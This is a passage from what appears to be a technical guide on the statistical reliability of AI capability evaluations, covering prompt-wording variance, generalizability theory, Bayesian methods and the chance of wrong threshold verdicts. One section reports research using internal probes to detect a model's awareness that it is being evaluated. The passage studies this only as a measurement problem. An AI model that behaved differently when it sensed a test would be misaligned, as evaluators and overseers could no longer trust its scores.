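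Messing found a larger difference with real data from MMLU, where the terms that involve the prompt made up 2.7% of the variance in a linear model and 6.1% in a logistic one. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the prompts. Both variance shares are rough estimates because Messing used four prompt variants.

A threshold is normally a percentage of correct answers, so the evaluator has to convert the results back from log-odds. The evaluator should convert each item's log-odds to a probability first and then average the probabilities. In the worked example, the model would get a typical item right about 77% of the time, but its average score is 64% because a minority of very hard items pull the average down. Comparing the 77% with the threshold of 62% would make the model look about 15 points above the threshold, when it is only 2 points above.

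When the score is in the middle of the range and no data are missing, the mean squares are usually good enough and are easier to check by hand. The logistic model is worth using when many items have success rates near 0% or 100%, as in a test that has become too easy, or when the evaluator wants to predict results on particular items. It still needs repeated runs, because with only one right-or-wrong answer in each cell, the evaluator can't tell whether a wording suits an item or the model was lucky.

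### Priors and HiBayES

When data are scarce, an evaluator can use *Bayesian* methods to add information from elsewhere. These methods combine a *prior* (how plausible each value is before the test) with the data to give a *posterior* (how plausible each value is afterwards). *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian framework and free software for AI evaluations, developed at the UK AI Security Institute.

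They start with the example of a company that becomes concerned when a model gets 25% of a test right. A model that scores 24.9% is hardly safer than one that scores 25.1%, so they want evaluators to report a range of plausible scores and compare that range with the threshold.

HiBayES is *hierarchical*, meaning it treats related results as draws from a shared distribution and estimates them together. If a model scores surprisingly low on one small coding test and higher on the others, the estimate for the small test moves towards the rest. This partial pooling makes estimates from small samples steadier, and Luettgau and colleagues say it works with fewer than 20 data points per test.

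In one example, HiBayES combines 1,257 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to coding tasks with 6,768 answers to reasoning tasks. The model scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. A plain average over all answers would be about 78%, because most of them are to reasoning tasks. HiBayES instead puts the overall score midway between the two scores and gives it a wide interval, since two areas provide little evidence about general ability. This helps anyone who reports a single score from tests of different lengths.

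Another advantage that Luettgau and colleagues claim for their method is mostly an artefact of the comparison. They say that conventional standard errors are much narrower than their intervals and may lead to overconfidence, but they compare one standard error with a 95% interval, which is normally about two standard errors on each side. With this much data, the two methods give similar 95% intervals for coding. The conventional interval would be 44% to 50%, and theirs is 44% to 49%.

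Their rule for comparing two AI models is also risky. If one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, they conclude that the models perform equally well. But a 20-item test can have an interval more than 40 points wide, which could easily contain the interval of a model that is 15 points better. A wide interval means the result is uncertain, so it shouldn't count as evidence that two models are equal or that one is safely below a threshold.

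HiBayES allows for differences between prompts, but none of its worked examples includes wording as a facet. An evaluator who adds it has to choose a prior for the standard deviation between wordings, and with only five wordings that choice can decide the result. For the spread between coding and reasoning, Luettgau and colleagues used a prior that puts 95% of its weight below about 0.2 on the log-odds scale. That prior did no harm there because thousands of answers outweighed it. Using the same prior for wordings would mean assuming that their standard deviation is almost certainly below 5 percentage points on an item the model gets right half the time. Five wordings would be too few to correct that assumption if it were wrong.

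A prior for the effect of prompt wording should come from studies of similar models and tests, but allow for much larger effects than those studies found. The evaluator should repeat the analysis with a wider prior and publish both results. If the verdict changes with the prior, the evaluation needs more wordings.

HiBayES also deals with items that a model either always or never gets right. Luettgau and colleagues ran four models ten times on each of the 165 tasks in GAIA, a test for AI agents. A model usually passed all ten attempts at a task or failed all ten. A *beta-binomial* model, which gives each task its own success rate drawn from a shared distribution, fitted these results better than an ordinary binomial model. Without this adjustment, an analysis would greatly overstate how much information ten attempts at one task provide.

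### Accuracy on this test, or on similar questions?

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make the choice between fixed and random items explicit in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3). They distinguish *benchmark accuracy*, the model's performance on the questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on all the similar questions the test could have included.

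In the worked example, item differences add √(0.12/100), or 3.5 percentage points, to the standard error of generalized accuracy. They add nothing to the standard error of benchmark accuracy, because the 100 items would be the same in any repetition.

Keller and colleagues analysed 22 frontier language models on three general tests, none of them a dangerous-capability evaluation. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, shows that the usual standard error is valid for generalized accuracy (accuracy across similar questions) but too wide for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the fixed set of questions in the test). Two models can therefore differ clearly on the fixed set even when there is no good evidence that they differ on similar questions. Logistic mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods did, but they require more assumptions about the data.

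They also split the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency across repeated runs of the same question. On two sets of reasoning tasks, a group of models had about the same average, 83%, but the variation had different sources. Results on questions about tables of data were consistent across runs but varied more between questions, while results on logic questions varied more across runs and less between questions. Extra runs would therefore improve reliability more on the logic test, and extra questions would improve it more on the tables test.

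Generalized accuracy is usually the right target for a dangerous-capability verdict, because the concern is whether a model can troubleshoot procedures beyond the 52 in the test. Benchmark accuracy can be appropriate when the threshold comes from experts who took the same test. A hard set of questions then lowers both the experts' and the model's scores, so part of the variation between items cancels when the scores are compared. The remaining variation comes from the model's strengths and weaknesses relative to the experts, so a different set of questions could still change the verdict.

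The NIST decomposition has no separate term for wording, so even its generalized accuracy covers only new questions asked in the same way. To cover other prompts, the evaluator has to add wording to the statistical model as another random facet and test enough wordings to estimate its variance.

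## How is the reliability of a different design projected?

An evaluator who has estimated the variance components can calculate how precise another design would be before running it. Statisticians call this calculation a *D study* (D for "decision"). It helps an evaluator choose, for example, between adding 100 more items and writing ten more wordings.

Doctors face a similar choice when they measure blood pressure. *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003) discusses a study in which Llabre and colleagues took three readings from each of 40 people in a laboratory, at home and at work. A single systolic reading, the higher of the two blood-pressure numbers, had a standard error of 4.8 millimetres of mercury in the laboratory and 15.3 at home. Averaging six home readings would reduce the error to 6.3. Llabre and colleagues concluded that one laboratory reading is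 enough to represent that day, but that at least six readings are needed at home.

### The error of an average score

Suppose an evaluator plans to give one AI model *n*_i items, each in *n*_w wordings and with *n*_e example sets, and to average all the answers. A wording affects every answer that uses it, so the average contains only *n*_w separate wording effects, and averaging them divides their variance by *n*_w. The interaction between item and wording takes a new value for each pair, so averaging divides its variance by *n*_i × *n*_w. The general rule is to divide each component by the number of conditions for every letter in its subscript. The effects are uncorrelated, so the results add up to the *absolute error variance*:

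σ²(Δ) = σ²_i/*n*_i + σ²_w/*n*_w + σ²_e/*n*_e + σ²_iw/(*n*_i*n*_w) + σ²_ie/(*n*_i*n*_e) + σ²_we/(*n*_w*n*_e) + σ²_iwe/(*n*_i*n*_w*n*_e)

Δ is the difference between the model's score and its *true score*, which is its average score over all the items, wordings and example sets the evaluator would accept. The standard error is the square root of σ²(Δ). Messing uses the same method for items, prompt variants and repeated runs, and reports the score ± 1.96 standard errors as a 95% interval.

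The next table applies the formula to invented variance components, because no published study seems to cross items, wordings and example sets on a dangerous-capability evaluation. The components add up to 0.24, which is the variance, μ(1 − μ), of a single right-or-wrong answer from a model with a true score of 60%. Wordings again shift the whole score by a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and example sets shift it by 3.

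A "prompt" in the table is one wording combined with one example set. The 20 prompts come from crossing five wordings with four example sets. The last four columns show how much each component contributes to the error variance, in squared percentage points.

| Component | Value | 200 items, one prompt | 4,000 items, one prompt | 200 items, each in the same 20 prompts | 200 items, a fresh prompt for each |
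|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.12 | 6.0 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Wording | 0.0016 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| Example set | 0.0009 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Item × wording | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Item × example set | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Wording × example set | 0.0004 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Residual | 0.0871 | 4.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.4 |
| **Error variance** | | 40.9 | 29.6 | 12.2 | 12.0 |
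| **Standard error, in points** | | 6.4 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| **Calls to the model** | | 200 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 200 |

### The floor under a long test

With 200 items and one prompt, the usual formula √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) gives a standard error of 3.5 points, but the actual standard error is 6.4. The formula omits the variance due to the wording, the example set and their combination, which is 29 of the total 40.9 squared points.

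Increasing the number of items to 4,000 lowers the standard error only to 5.4 points. As *n*_i grows, every term that contains it shrinks towards zero, and the error variance approaches

σ²_w/*n*_w + σ²_e/*n*_e + σ²_we/(*n*_w*n*_e)

With one wording and one example set, the error variance cannot fall below 0.0029, a standard error of 5.4 points, however many items the test has. The usual formula understates the standard error by a larger factor as the test gets longer. For 4,000 items it gives 0.8 points, about a seventh of the true value.

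Repeated runs help even less. Asking the original 200 items 20 times each with the same prompt would also take 4,000 calls, but the standard error would fall only from 6.4 to 6.1 points, even if the whole residual were chance variation between runs.

School testing shows the same effect. Brennan analyses a Californian science assessment in which each student did five practical tasks and three raters marked each one. The scores had a reliability of 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten tasks with one rater each would raise this to 0.80, with ten marks per student instead of 15. Students' results varied a lot from task to task, while the raters mostly agreed, so extra raters added less information than extra tasks would.

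The Spearman–Brown formula, the standard formula for lengthening a test, treats all error as one quantity that shrinks with every additional mark. It can therefore overestimate the gain from adding a rater. With five tasks and one rater, the reliability for ranking students was 0.70. A second rater doubles the number of marks, which should raise reliability to 0.82 according to the formula, but a D study projects only 0.72.

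### A fresh prompt for every item

Instance-level randomization asks each item once, with a newly drawn wording and example set for every item. With 200 items, it gives the same standard error as the crossed design with a twentieth as many model calls. The variance components show why fewer calls are enough.

In the crossed design, the evaluator makes 4,000 calls but samples only five wordings, so the average still contains a fifth of the wording variance. The 20 calls about each item also share that item's difficulty. With fresh prompts, the evaluator samples 200 wordings and 200 example sets in 200 calls, so the prompt effects nearly disappear from the average. Half of the remaining error comes from the choice of items.

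Every answer is now an independent draw from all the acceptable combinations of item, wording and example set. Its variance is the sum of all the components, so the error variance of the average is

σ²(Δ) = (σ²_i + σ²_w + σ²_e + σ²_iw + σ²_ie + σ²_we + σ²_iwe)/*n*_i = μ(1 − μ)/*n*_i

This is the usual formula, and it is correct here. The evaluator doesn't need to know the individual variance components, because for right-or-wrong answers they always add up to μ(1 − μ). Suppose the standard deviation between wordings is 8 points instead of 4, and the residual is smaller so that the total stays the same. The standard error then rises from 6.4 to 9.4 points for 200 items with one prompt, and from 3.5 to 4.7 for the crossed design. With fresh prompts it stays at 3.5.

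The method needs a large pool of wordings. If the evaluator spreads the 20 combinations of only five wordings and four example sets evenly over the 200 items, the standard error is 4.2 points. This still takes only 200 calls, but the score's error variance now includes a fifth of the wording variance. With 20 wordings and 20 example sets, the standard error is 3.6 points, so a few dozen of each would be nearly as reliable as 200.

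The wordings need to differ substantially, because 20 small edits of one sentence may all have the same effect on scores. Example sets are easier to produce in large numbers, but those drawn from the same 20 solved questions overlap, so they are not fully independent. Using every wording about equally often also helps. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) balances its sample this way, treating prompt templates and examples as groups to sample from.

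With fresh prompts, as with other nested designs, the results can't show which facet caused the error. A similar problem arises with the invented writing test in Brennan's instructional module. In the crossed version, where the same two raters mark all three essay topics, the error variance for ranking people is 0.09. If each topic has its own two raters, it falls to 0.077 because six raters contribute instead of two. But an investigator with only the second kind of data could not separate the raters' general harshness from their harshness on particular topics, and so could not project the error of the crossed version.

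Messing recommends a small pilot study that varies all the factors likely to differ in use, followed by a main study designed around the largest ones. In his applications, one or two factors usually accounted for most of the variance. The largest was most often which language model judged the answers, while temperature and further runs mattered much less. None of these applications was a dangerous-capability evaluation. An evaluator with a new biology test could run a crossed pilot to see whether wording matters, and could then use fresh prompts in the main evaluation.

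### Spending more calls

An evaluator can also draw several fresh prompts for each item. With *k* prompts per item, the error variance is

σ²(Δ) = σ²_i/*n*_i + σ²_rest/(*n*_i*k*)

where σ²_rest is the sum of all the components except σ²_i. In the example it is 0.12. Two fresh prompts per item give a standard error of 3.0 points for 400 calls, and the differences between the two answers to each item provide an estimate of σ²_rest. Twenty prompts per item give 2.5 points for 4,000 calls, compared with 3.5 for the crossed design at the same cost. Beyond that, more calls are almost useless, because the 200 items alone cause an error of 2.4 points.

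Stanford AIMS Lab treats the D study as a budgeting problem, in which an evaluator looks for the design that gives the highest reliability for the money. In its example, items are cheap because each needs only a call to a model, and human raters are expensive. The costs may be the other way round in a biology evaluation, where scientists have to write and check every question but another call costs little. For the formula above, the most economical number of prompts per item is

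*k* = √((σ²_rest/σ²_i) × (cost of an item/cost of a call))

The two variances in the example are equal, so if an item costs $100 to write and a call costs $1 including marking, *k* is 10. If the items already exist, their cost no longer matters, and the evaluator can add prompts until the item term dominates.

The item term disappears if the evaluator treats the items as fixed and so measures what NIST calls benchmark accuracy. The standard error would then be 5.9 points for the 200 items with one prompt, and 2.4 points for the same items with a new prompt for each. The single-prompt error hardly falls because most of it comes from the prompt.

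### Reliability for ranking and reliability for level

A standard error is in points, but people often want reliability as a number from 0 to 1. Generalizability theory has two coefficients on this scale. Both compare the variance of true scores across several AI models, σ²_m, with an error variance.

The *relative coefficient*, Eρ², is for ranking:

Eρ² = σ²_m/(σ²_m + σ²(δ))

The relative error variance, σ²(δ), includes only the variance from interactions between a model and a condition of measurement, such as σ²_mw/*n*_w, because only these interactions can change how the models rank.

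The *absolute coefficient*, Φ, is for judging the level of a score:

Φ = σ²_m/(σ²_m + σ²(Δ))

Absolute error also includes the general effects. Judging whether a model crosses a threshold requires absolute error, because a wording that raises every model's score can put one of them above the threshold.

Brennan's hypothetical writing test shows the effect of treating topics as fixed. The variance between people is 0.25. With three topics and two raters, the relative error variance is 0.09 and the absolute error variance is 0.12, so Eρ² is 0.74 and Φ is 0.68. Fixing the topics raises the coefficients to 0.88 and 0.86. The essays and marks are the same, but the conclusion now covers only those three topics. Fixing every facet would eliminate error by definition, but the investigator could not generalise beyond the conditions tested.

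The coefficients depend on which other models are in the study, which is a weakness when the verdict concerns a single AI model. Suppose the evaluator uses 200 items and one prompt, with a standard error of 6.4 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, Φ is 0.71. If the models are more alike, with a standard deviation of 5 points, Φ falls to 0.38, even though the score of the model being judged is equally precise in both cases.

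Equal increases in a coefficient also don't require equal percentage increases in the number of items. Brennan calculates that raising Eρ² from 0.50 to 0.55 takes 22% more items, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 takes 111% more. He advises researchers to report error variances alongside the coefficients. For a verdict about one model, the standard error is usually more useful than the coefficient.

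### The chance of a wrong verdict

Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, stress that researchers should report reliability for the scores on which people base decisions. A verdict of "above" or "below" a threshold is a kind of two-valued score, so researchers should report how often it would be wrong.

Suppose the threshold is 55% and the model's true score is 60%. The evaluator wrongly passes the model as safe if its measured score falls below 55%. With a standard error of 6.4 points, the threshold is 5/6.4 = 0.78 standard errors below the true score, so the chance of a wrong pass is about 22% if measured scores are normally distributed. The table gives the same calculation for the other designs and for two other true scores, assuming the components are constant over this range.

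| True score | 200 items, one prompt | 4,000 items, one prompt | 200 items, each in the same 20 prompts | 200 items, a fresh prompt for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 38% | 36% | 28% | 28% |
| 60% | 22% | 18% | 8% | 7% |
| 65% | 6% | 3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

An evaluator who used one prompt and the usual formula would calculate a 7% chance of wrongly passing the model whose true score is 60%, but the real chance is three times as high. None of the designs gives much protection against this error when the true score is only two points above the threshold.

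*A priori reliability of tests with cut score* (Magnano, Tannoia and Andrà, 2013) calculates a curve of this kind for educational tests, showing the probability of misclassifying a person at each level of ability. The calculation is exact because it uses the probability of every possible raw score instead of the bell-curve approximation. It assumes the Rasch model, in which only a person's ability and an item's difficulty affect the chance of a right answer, so an evaluator would have to add the effects of wording and examples to the model.

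Another measure of reliability is how often two evaluators would reach the same verdict. If each independently chooses 200 items and one prompt, they agree about 66% of the time on the model with a true score of 60%. In about 5% of cases they agree on the wrong verdict. With fresh prompts for every item, agreement rises to 86%. If the evaluators use the same 200 items but each choose one prompt, their scores typically differ by about 8 points.

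*Pass-Fail Reliability for Tests With Cut Scores* (Breyer and Lewis, 1994) uses a single test session to estimate how consistently two full tests would classify people. It divides the test into two halves, each with its own cut score, and bases the estimate on these. The method would overestimate the reliability of an AI evaluation with one prompt, because both halves would share the same wording and examples. A prompt that lowered the score would lower it in both halves, and the method would count their agreement as reliability.

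A threshold verdict can lack an error estimate, as in Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*. Irregular, an AI security company, sorts challenges by difficulty and plots the model's success rate at each level. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a preset success rate, such as 10%. The company recommends running each evaluation several times because AI systems are inconsistent, but it does not calculate how far the crossing point might move.

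A model that can solve 10% of all challenges at one difficulty level would solve none of a sample of 20 about 12% of the time. If all the levels use the same wording, that wording could also raise or lower the scores at every level.

### A coefficient for thresholds

In 1977 Brennan and Michael Kane proposed a coefficient that takes the threshold into account. They called it Φ(λ), where λ is the threshold:

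Φ(λ) = (σ²_m + (μ − λ)²)/(σ²_m + (μ − λ)² + σ²(Δ))

Here μ is the average true score of all the models in the study. The formula comes from measuring the agreement between two tests of the same model by subtracting the threshold from each score and multiplying the two differences. The product is large and positive if both scores are far from the threshold on the same side, and negative if they are on opposite sides. The top line of the formula is the average product over many models and repetitions, and the bottom line is what that average would be if each model's second score always equalled its first.

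If models average 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the test has 200 items and one prompt, Φ(λ) is 0.75 for a threshold of 55% and 0.96 for a threshold of 30%. It is lowest, at 0.71, when the threshold equals the models' average, where it is the same as Φ. *Using Generalizability Theory to Estimate the Dependability of Individual Cut Scores* (2025) shows the same pattern with a personality questionnaire, where decisions at a particular cut score can be more dependable than the scores as a whole.

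If the evaluator estimates Φ(λ) by using the observed average for μ, chance error makes the squared distance between that average and the threshold too large, on average. Brennan corrects this by subtracting the estimated variance of the observed average from the squared distance.

A high Φ(λ) can give false reassurance about a new model, because the coefficient describes a group of models and a company usually has to decide about one. If earlier models averaged 30%, the threshold is 55% and the error variance is the same, the coefficient is about 0.95 because most of those models were far from the threshold. A new model with a true score of 60% still has a 22% chance of wrongly passing.

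Kane later proposed an *error–tolerance ratio*, which divides the standard error by the largest error that is acceptable for the decision. He argues that the purpose of a measurement determines how much error matters. An error of an ounce is trivial on a bathroom scale but unacceptable on a laboratory scale for weighing tissue. For one model, the natural tolerance is the distance between its true score and the threshold. This distance is 5 points in the example, so the ratio is 1.3 with one prompt and 0.7 with fresh prompts. The true score is unknown before the evaluation, so the evaluator has to decide the smallest excess over the threshold that the test must be able to detect.

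### When one mistake costs more than the other

So far the evaluator has given the verdict "below" whenever the score is under the threshold. This rule treats the two possible mistakes alike, although releasing a dangerous model may do far more harm than delaying a safe one.

An evaluator can guard against the worse mistake with a *one-sided bound*, giving the verdict "below" only if the score plus 1.645 standard errors is under the threshold. If the true score is exactly at the threshold, the evaluator wrongly passes the model 5% of the time, and less often if the true score is higher.

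The required margin depends on the design. For a threshold of 55%, a model tested with 200 items and one prompt must score below 44.5% to pass. With a fresh prompt for every item, it must score below 49.3%. If a safe model's true score is 45%, the evaluator would fail to clear it 53% of the time with one prompt, but only 11% with fresh prompts. A more reliable design therefore clears more safe models at the same level of protection, which benefits the company as well as the public.

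The 5% is a convention, and we can derive the figure from the costs instead. Let a missed danger cost *c* times as much as a false alarm, and let *P* be the probability, given the score, that the model is above the threshold. The expected cost of passing the model is *P* × *c*, and the expected cost of restricting it is 1 − *P*. Restricting it is cheaper when

*P* > 1/(1 + *c*)

If missing a danger is 19 times as bad as restricting a model unnecessarily, the evaluator should restrict the model whenever *P* is above 5%. This gives the same margin as the one-sided 95% bound if all true scores in the area were about equally plausible before the test. If missing a danger is only four times as bad, the limit rises to 20%, and the margin shrinks to 5.4 points with one prompt or 2.9 with fresh prompts.

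This calculation assigns the same penalty to every missed danger, whether the model is one point over the threshold or thirty. A model far above the threshold would probably do more harm, but the evaluator is also much less likely to miss the danger. The penalties are a matter of judgement, but an evaluator who states them before the test at least lets outsiders see how the margin was set.

### What the projection assumes

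In a D study, the evaluator assumes that the components will be the same in the new evaluation, but they can't be the same for a model with a very different score. The components in the example sum to 0.24, but for a model with a true score of 90% the variance of a right-or-wrong answer is only 0.09. The more dangerous mistake is to estimate the components on an old model that scored 10% and use them for a new one that scores 60%, because the evaluator would then expect much less error than the new evaluation will have. Lee and Harris note that standard errors typically vary across score levels and describe *conditional* standard errors, which researchers calculate separately for each level.

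To support a verdict, the test also needs items whose difficulty matches abilities near the threshold, so that it can distinguish between models there. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that a benchmark can have high overall reliability and still be unreliable for the strongest models. If every item is easy for a model, its answers give almost no information about how capable it is.

The projected chances of a wrong verdict also depend on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve. That is reasonable when the score averages over many wordings, but with one wording, most of the error may come from a single draw from a distribution whose shape nobody knows. Suppose nine wordings in ten raise the score by 1.3 points and the tenth lowers it by 12, perhaps because the model misunderstands it. The standard deviation is again 4 points. If wording were the only source of error, a bell curve would give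 a 0.6% chance of wrongly passing a model 10 points above the threshold. The real chance is 10%, because the evaluator picks the bad wording one time in ten.

The wordings in the G study must also come from the range that different evaluators would use. Five wordings by one careful researcher may be much more alike than wordings by different evaluators, and the estimated reliability will then be too high. Fresh prompts don't solve this problem if they come from too narrow a pool. With the blood-pressure readings, someone who had only the laboratory data would have concluded that a single reading is enough, and would have applied that to home readings, which have three times the error.

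The components are estimates, so any projection from them is uncertain too. Gringras projected that using 12 tests and eight set-ups would raise the relative coefficient of his AI safety tests, none of which measured dangerous capabilities, from 0.251 to 0.51. The projected error variance is about a third of the original, mainly because the projection triples the number of tests. But the projection is based on the same five models as the original coefficient, so it is also very uncertain.

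*Knowledge without Wisdom* calculates an interval for each coefficient by using many plausible sets of components, drawn from a Bayesian posterior, instead of a single best estimate. An evaluator can likewise calculate a planned design's chance of a wrong verdict under each set. If that chance is 8% under the best estimate but 25% under other plausible values, the evaluator should test more wordings before settling on the design, or use fresh prompts, because the standard error would then hardly depend on the components.

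## How many prompts have studies of real evaluations found necessary?

The projections so far used invented variance components. Several researchers have estimated real ones, or tried more prompts until the average score settled. The number of prompts they found necessary ranges from one or two to well over a hundred. None of this research was on a dangerous-capability evaluation.

### When the grader matters more than the wording

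Messing calls his version of generalizability theory "total evaluation error". His data on AILuminate, a test of chatbot safety, consist of 141 replies from four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, to 36 of the test's prompts. He varied the wording of the three judges' instructions but kept the replies the same.

The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, differences between replies for 20.8%, and disagreement between judges about particular replies for 16.7%. The wording of the instructions mattered mainly because it affected different judges differently. About 94% of the replies were clearly safe, so the judges disagreed mostly about a few borderline cases.

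Messing used these components to compare 360 possible designs. The usual design has one judge and one wording. Three judges with three wordings each would reduce the standard error by 49%, for nine times as many calls. Going on to five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would take 120 times as many calls as the usual design and reduce the standard error by only another 5%. Most of the 49% probably comes from the extra judges, since the wording had almost no effect of its own. (MLCommons, the non-profit that publishes AILuminate, paid his salary for this work, although the result hardly flatters the benchmark.)

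The recommendation to use three wordings is about the instructions given to a judge. It applies to a dangerous-capability test in which a language model marks free-text answers, such as Amazon's version of BioLP-Bench. It doesn't cover how many wordings of the test itself to give the model under evaluation.

Wording mattered more in Messing's study of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. He had three judges score 4,676 of these matches under five wordings of the instructions. A conventional 95% interval from one judge and one wording worked reasonably well with 100 matches per model. With 2,000 matches per model, it contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time, because the interval had narrowed around the result for that one judge and wording.

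He also calculated how much a developer could gain by entering 27 versions of a model and publishing only the best score. With one judge and one wording, the expected gain on this task was 56 points on Arena's chess-style rating scale. Using either five wordings or three judges lowered it to 46, and using both lowered it to 32. Averaging over all 15 combinations of wording and judge also raised agreement with the human voters from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges gave scores on a five-point scale.

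### How many judges?

*Ask Which, Not How Good* has much more data on judges, about 350,000 judgments. Nine language models scored answers from 42 systems on a scale from 0 to 5, three times each. The questions came from three popular tests of chat quality and a set the paper's author selected because it separated systems well.

With one judge, adding questions can't raise the relative coefficient, the reliability for ranking, above a ceiling of

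σ²_s/(σ²_s + σ²_sj)

where σ²_s is the variance between systems and σ²_sj is the interaction between system and judge. If one judge happens to favour a particular system's style, it will favour that style on every question. The table shows this ceiling for each set of questions, and the number of judges needed to reach a reliability of 0.80 with 30 questions.

| Questions from | Ceiling, all nine judges | Judges needed | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed |
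|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |
| Selected set | 0.746 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 |

The nine judges include a deliberately weak model, an old one, and a second copy of a judge already on the panel. Leaving those three out reduces the number of judges needed for MT-Bench from 25 to 5. The figure of 25 also depends on the number of questions. At a ceiling of 0.600, three judges would be enough with unlimited questions, but with 30 questions, the choice of questions alone introduces nearly as much error as a reliability of 0.80 allows.

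Better marking instructions reduced the number of judges needed. On the same MT-Bench material, the number fell from 18 to 3 when judges used the benchmark's own instructions, 1–10 scale and reference answers. When judges compared each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, a single judge was enough. But this method introduced another bias. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so an evaluator has to show each pair in both orders.

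*Ask Which, Not How Good* does not report how many prompt wordings are needed for the systems being tested. It tests 14 models with three prompt configurations each and counts every configuration as a separate system, for a total of 42. Differences caused by the prompt are therefore treated as real differences between systems rather than as error. Reliability would probably be lower if the goal were to rank the 14 models regardless of prompt.

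But if an evaluation uses only one wording, adding items also can't raise the reliability of a ranking above σ²_m/(σ²_m + σ²_mw).

Stored replies can also hide run-to-run variation. In this project, the service that passed requests to the judges at first returned an identical stored reply for 99.8% of the repeats. An evaluator who missed this would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent. The same fault could make a model under test look consistent too.

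### One faulty wording among five

MMLU has an answer key, so it needs no judge. Messing gave 200 MMLU questions to three models in four wordings, at three temperatures, with eight runs of each combination. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average score, and all the terms involving the wording together accounted for 2.7%.

That 2.7% is what remains after averaging over four wordings. The wording terms shrink in proportion to the number of wordings, so with only one wording, they would be four times as large, or a still modest 10% or so of the total. The 1.4-point range in average accuracy across the four wordings suggests a standard deviation of about 0.7 points.

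Messing then asked how best to use a fixed number of calls. After a pilot with 30 questions, his method added the other 170 questions before any new wordings. Asking each question three times in one wording gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error for the same number of calls. Most dangerous-capability tests have no more than a few hundred questions, so their evaluators will often run out of questions, and then only new wordings can help.

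He had originally written a fifth wording that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the replies to it were cut off before they reached an answer. If he had kept this wording and marked those replies wrong, the share of variance due to wording would have risen from 2.7% to 70%.

The evaluator needs to read some replies and remove one bad prompt, not add dozens of wordings as the 70% alone might suggest. Messing excludes that prompt because he requires all wordings to ask for the same answer format. The exclusion is easy to defend, since cut-off replies show very little about what a model knows. But the size of the wording component depends heavily on this decision, which the evaluator makes before doing any statistics.

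### Prompts that reverse a result

The most pessimistic figures come from research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. Researchers look for signs of this ability inside the model with a *probe*. To build one, they record the model's internal activity on prompts that announce an evaluation and on prompts that read like ordinary use, then subtract one average from the other. They score the model by how well this difference separates new test and non-test prompts.

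In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six descriptions of an evaluation and six of ordinary use, then used each of the 36 possible pairs to build a probe for four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The prompts all contained exactly the same task text.

Larger models tended to score higher with 21 of the pairs and lower with the other 15. The correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. This range includes the results of two earlier studies that disagreed about whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Noël also split the questions in half at random and found that a pair's trend in one half predicted its trend in the other quite well, so the trend depends on the choice of pair and is not just noise.

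Only 0.8% of the variance in the scores came from differences between the models. With one prompt pair, the relative coefficient was 0.018, and unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, because the model-by-prompt interaction was 13.4 times as large as the model-by-item interaction. Unlimited prompt pairs with the same number of items would raise it to 0.541, so researchers would need more items as well as many more pairs to reach 0.80.

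Noël therefore gives several answers to the question of how many prompts are needed:

| Assumption | Prompts needed for a reliability of 0.80 |
|---|---|
| The four models differ as little as he measured | no number is enough with the same items |
| The four models differ as much as published scores suggest | about 9 pairs |
| Components from OLMo-2, another family of open models | 10 pairs |
| Components that separate the two halves of each pair | 56 descriptions of an evaluation |

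The first two rows use the same error estimates and differ only in the assumed gap between the four models. The published scores span 0.102, on a scale where 0 means no separation and 0.5 means perfect separation. When Noël averaged over all his prompt pairs, the same models spanned only 0.023. Ranking models takes far more measurement when they are nearly equal, so a low reliability can mean that the models are alike, not that the test is unusually noisy.

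The 56 in the last row shows why prompts built by combining parts should not be treated as independent. The 36 pairs contain only six descriptions of an evaluation and six of ordinary use. Treating them as 36 independent prompts makes the reliability of the full design appear to be 0.629, while the correct analysis, which treats the two halves as separate facets, gives 0.257. Similarly, an evaluator who combines six instructions with six layouts has 36 prompts but has sampled only six instructions.

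These numbers are a poor guide to a capability test, partly because the descriptions put the model in different situations instead of paraphrasing the same one. One tells the model it is an agent partway through a job with no grader involved, and another says it is chatting privately with an ordinary person. An evaluator would not expect a virology score to stay the same after such a large change. The estimates of variance between models also come from only four small models, and when Noël repeated the study on two other model families, the reliability with one pair ranged from 0.012 to 0.263. But on all three families the choice of prompt mattered more than the choice of items.

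### Adding prompts until the average settles

An evaluator who only wants to know how many prompts give a stable average score can skip the variance components. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) treats all the prompts that preserve a test's meaning as one population. It calls an evaluation reliable if the average over a random sample of these prompts is likely to be close to the average over the whole population. It suggests that the two averages should differ by at most one percentage point with a probability of at least 90%.

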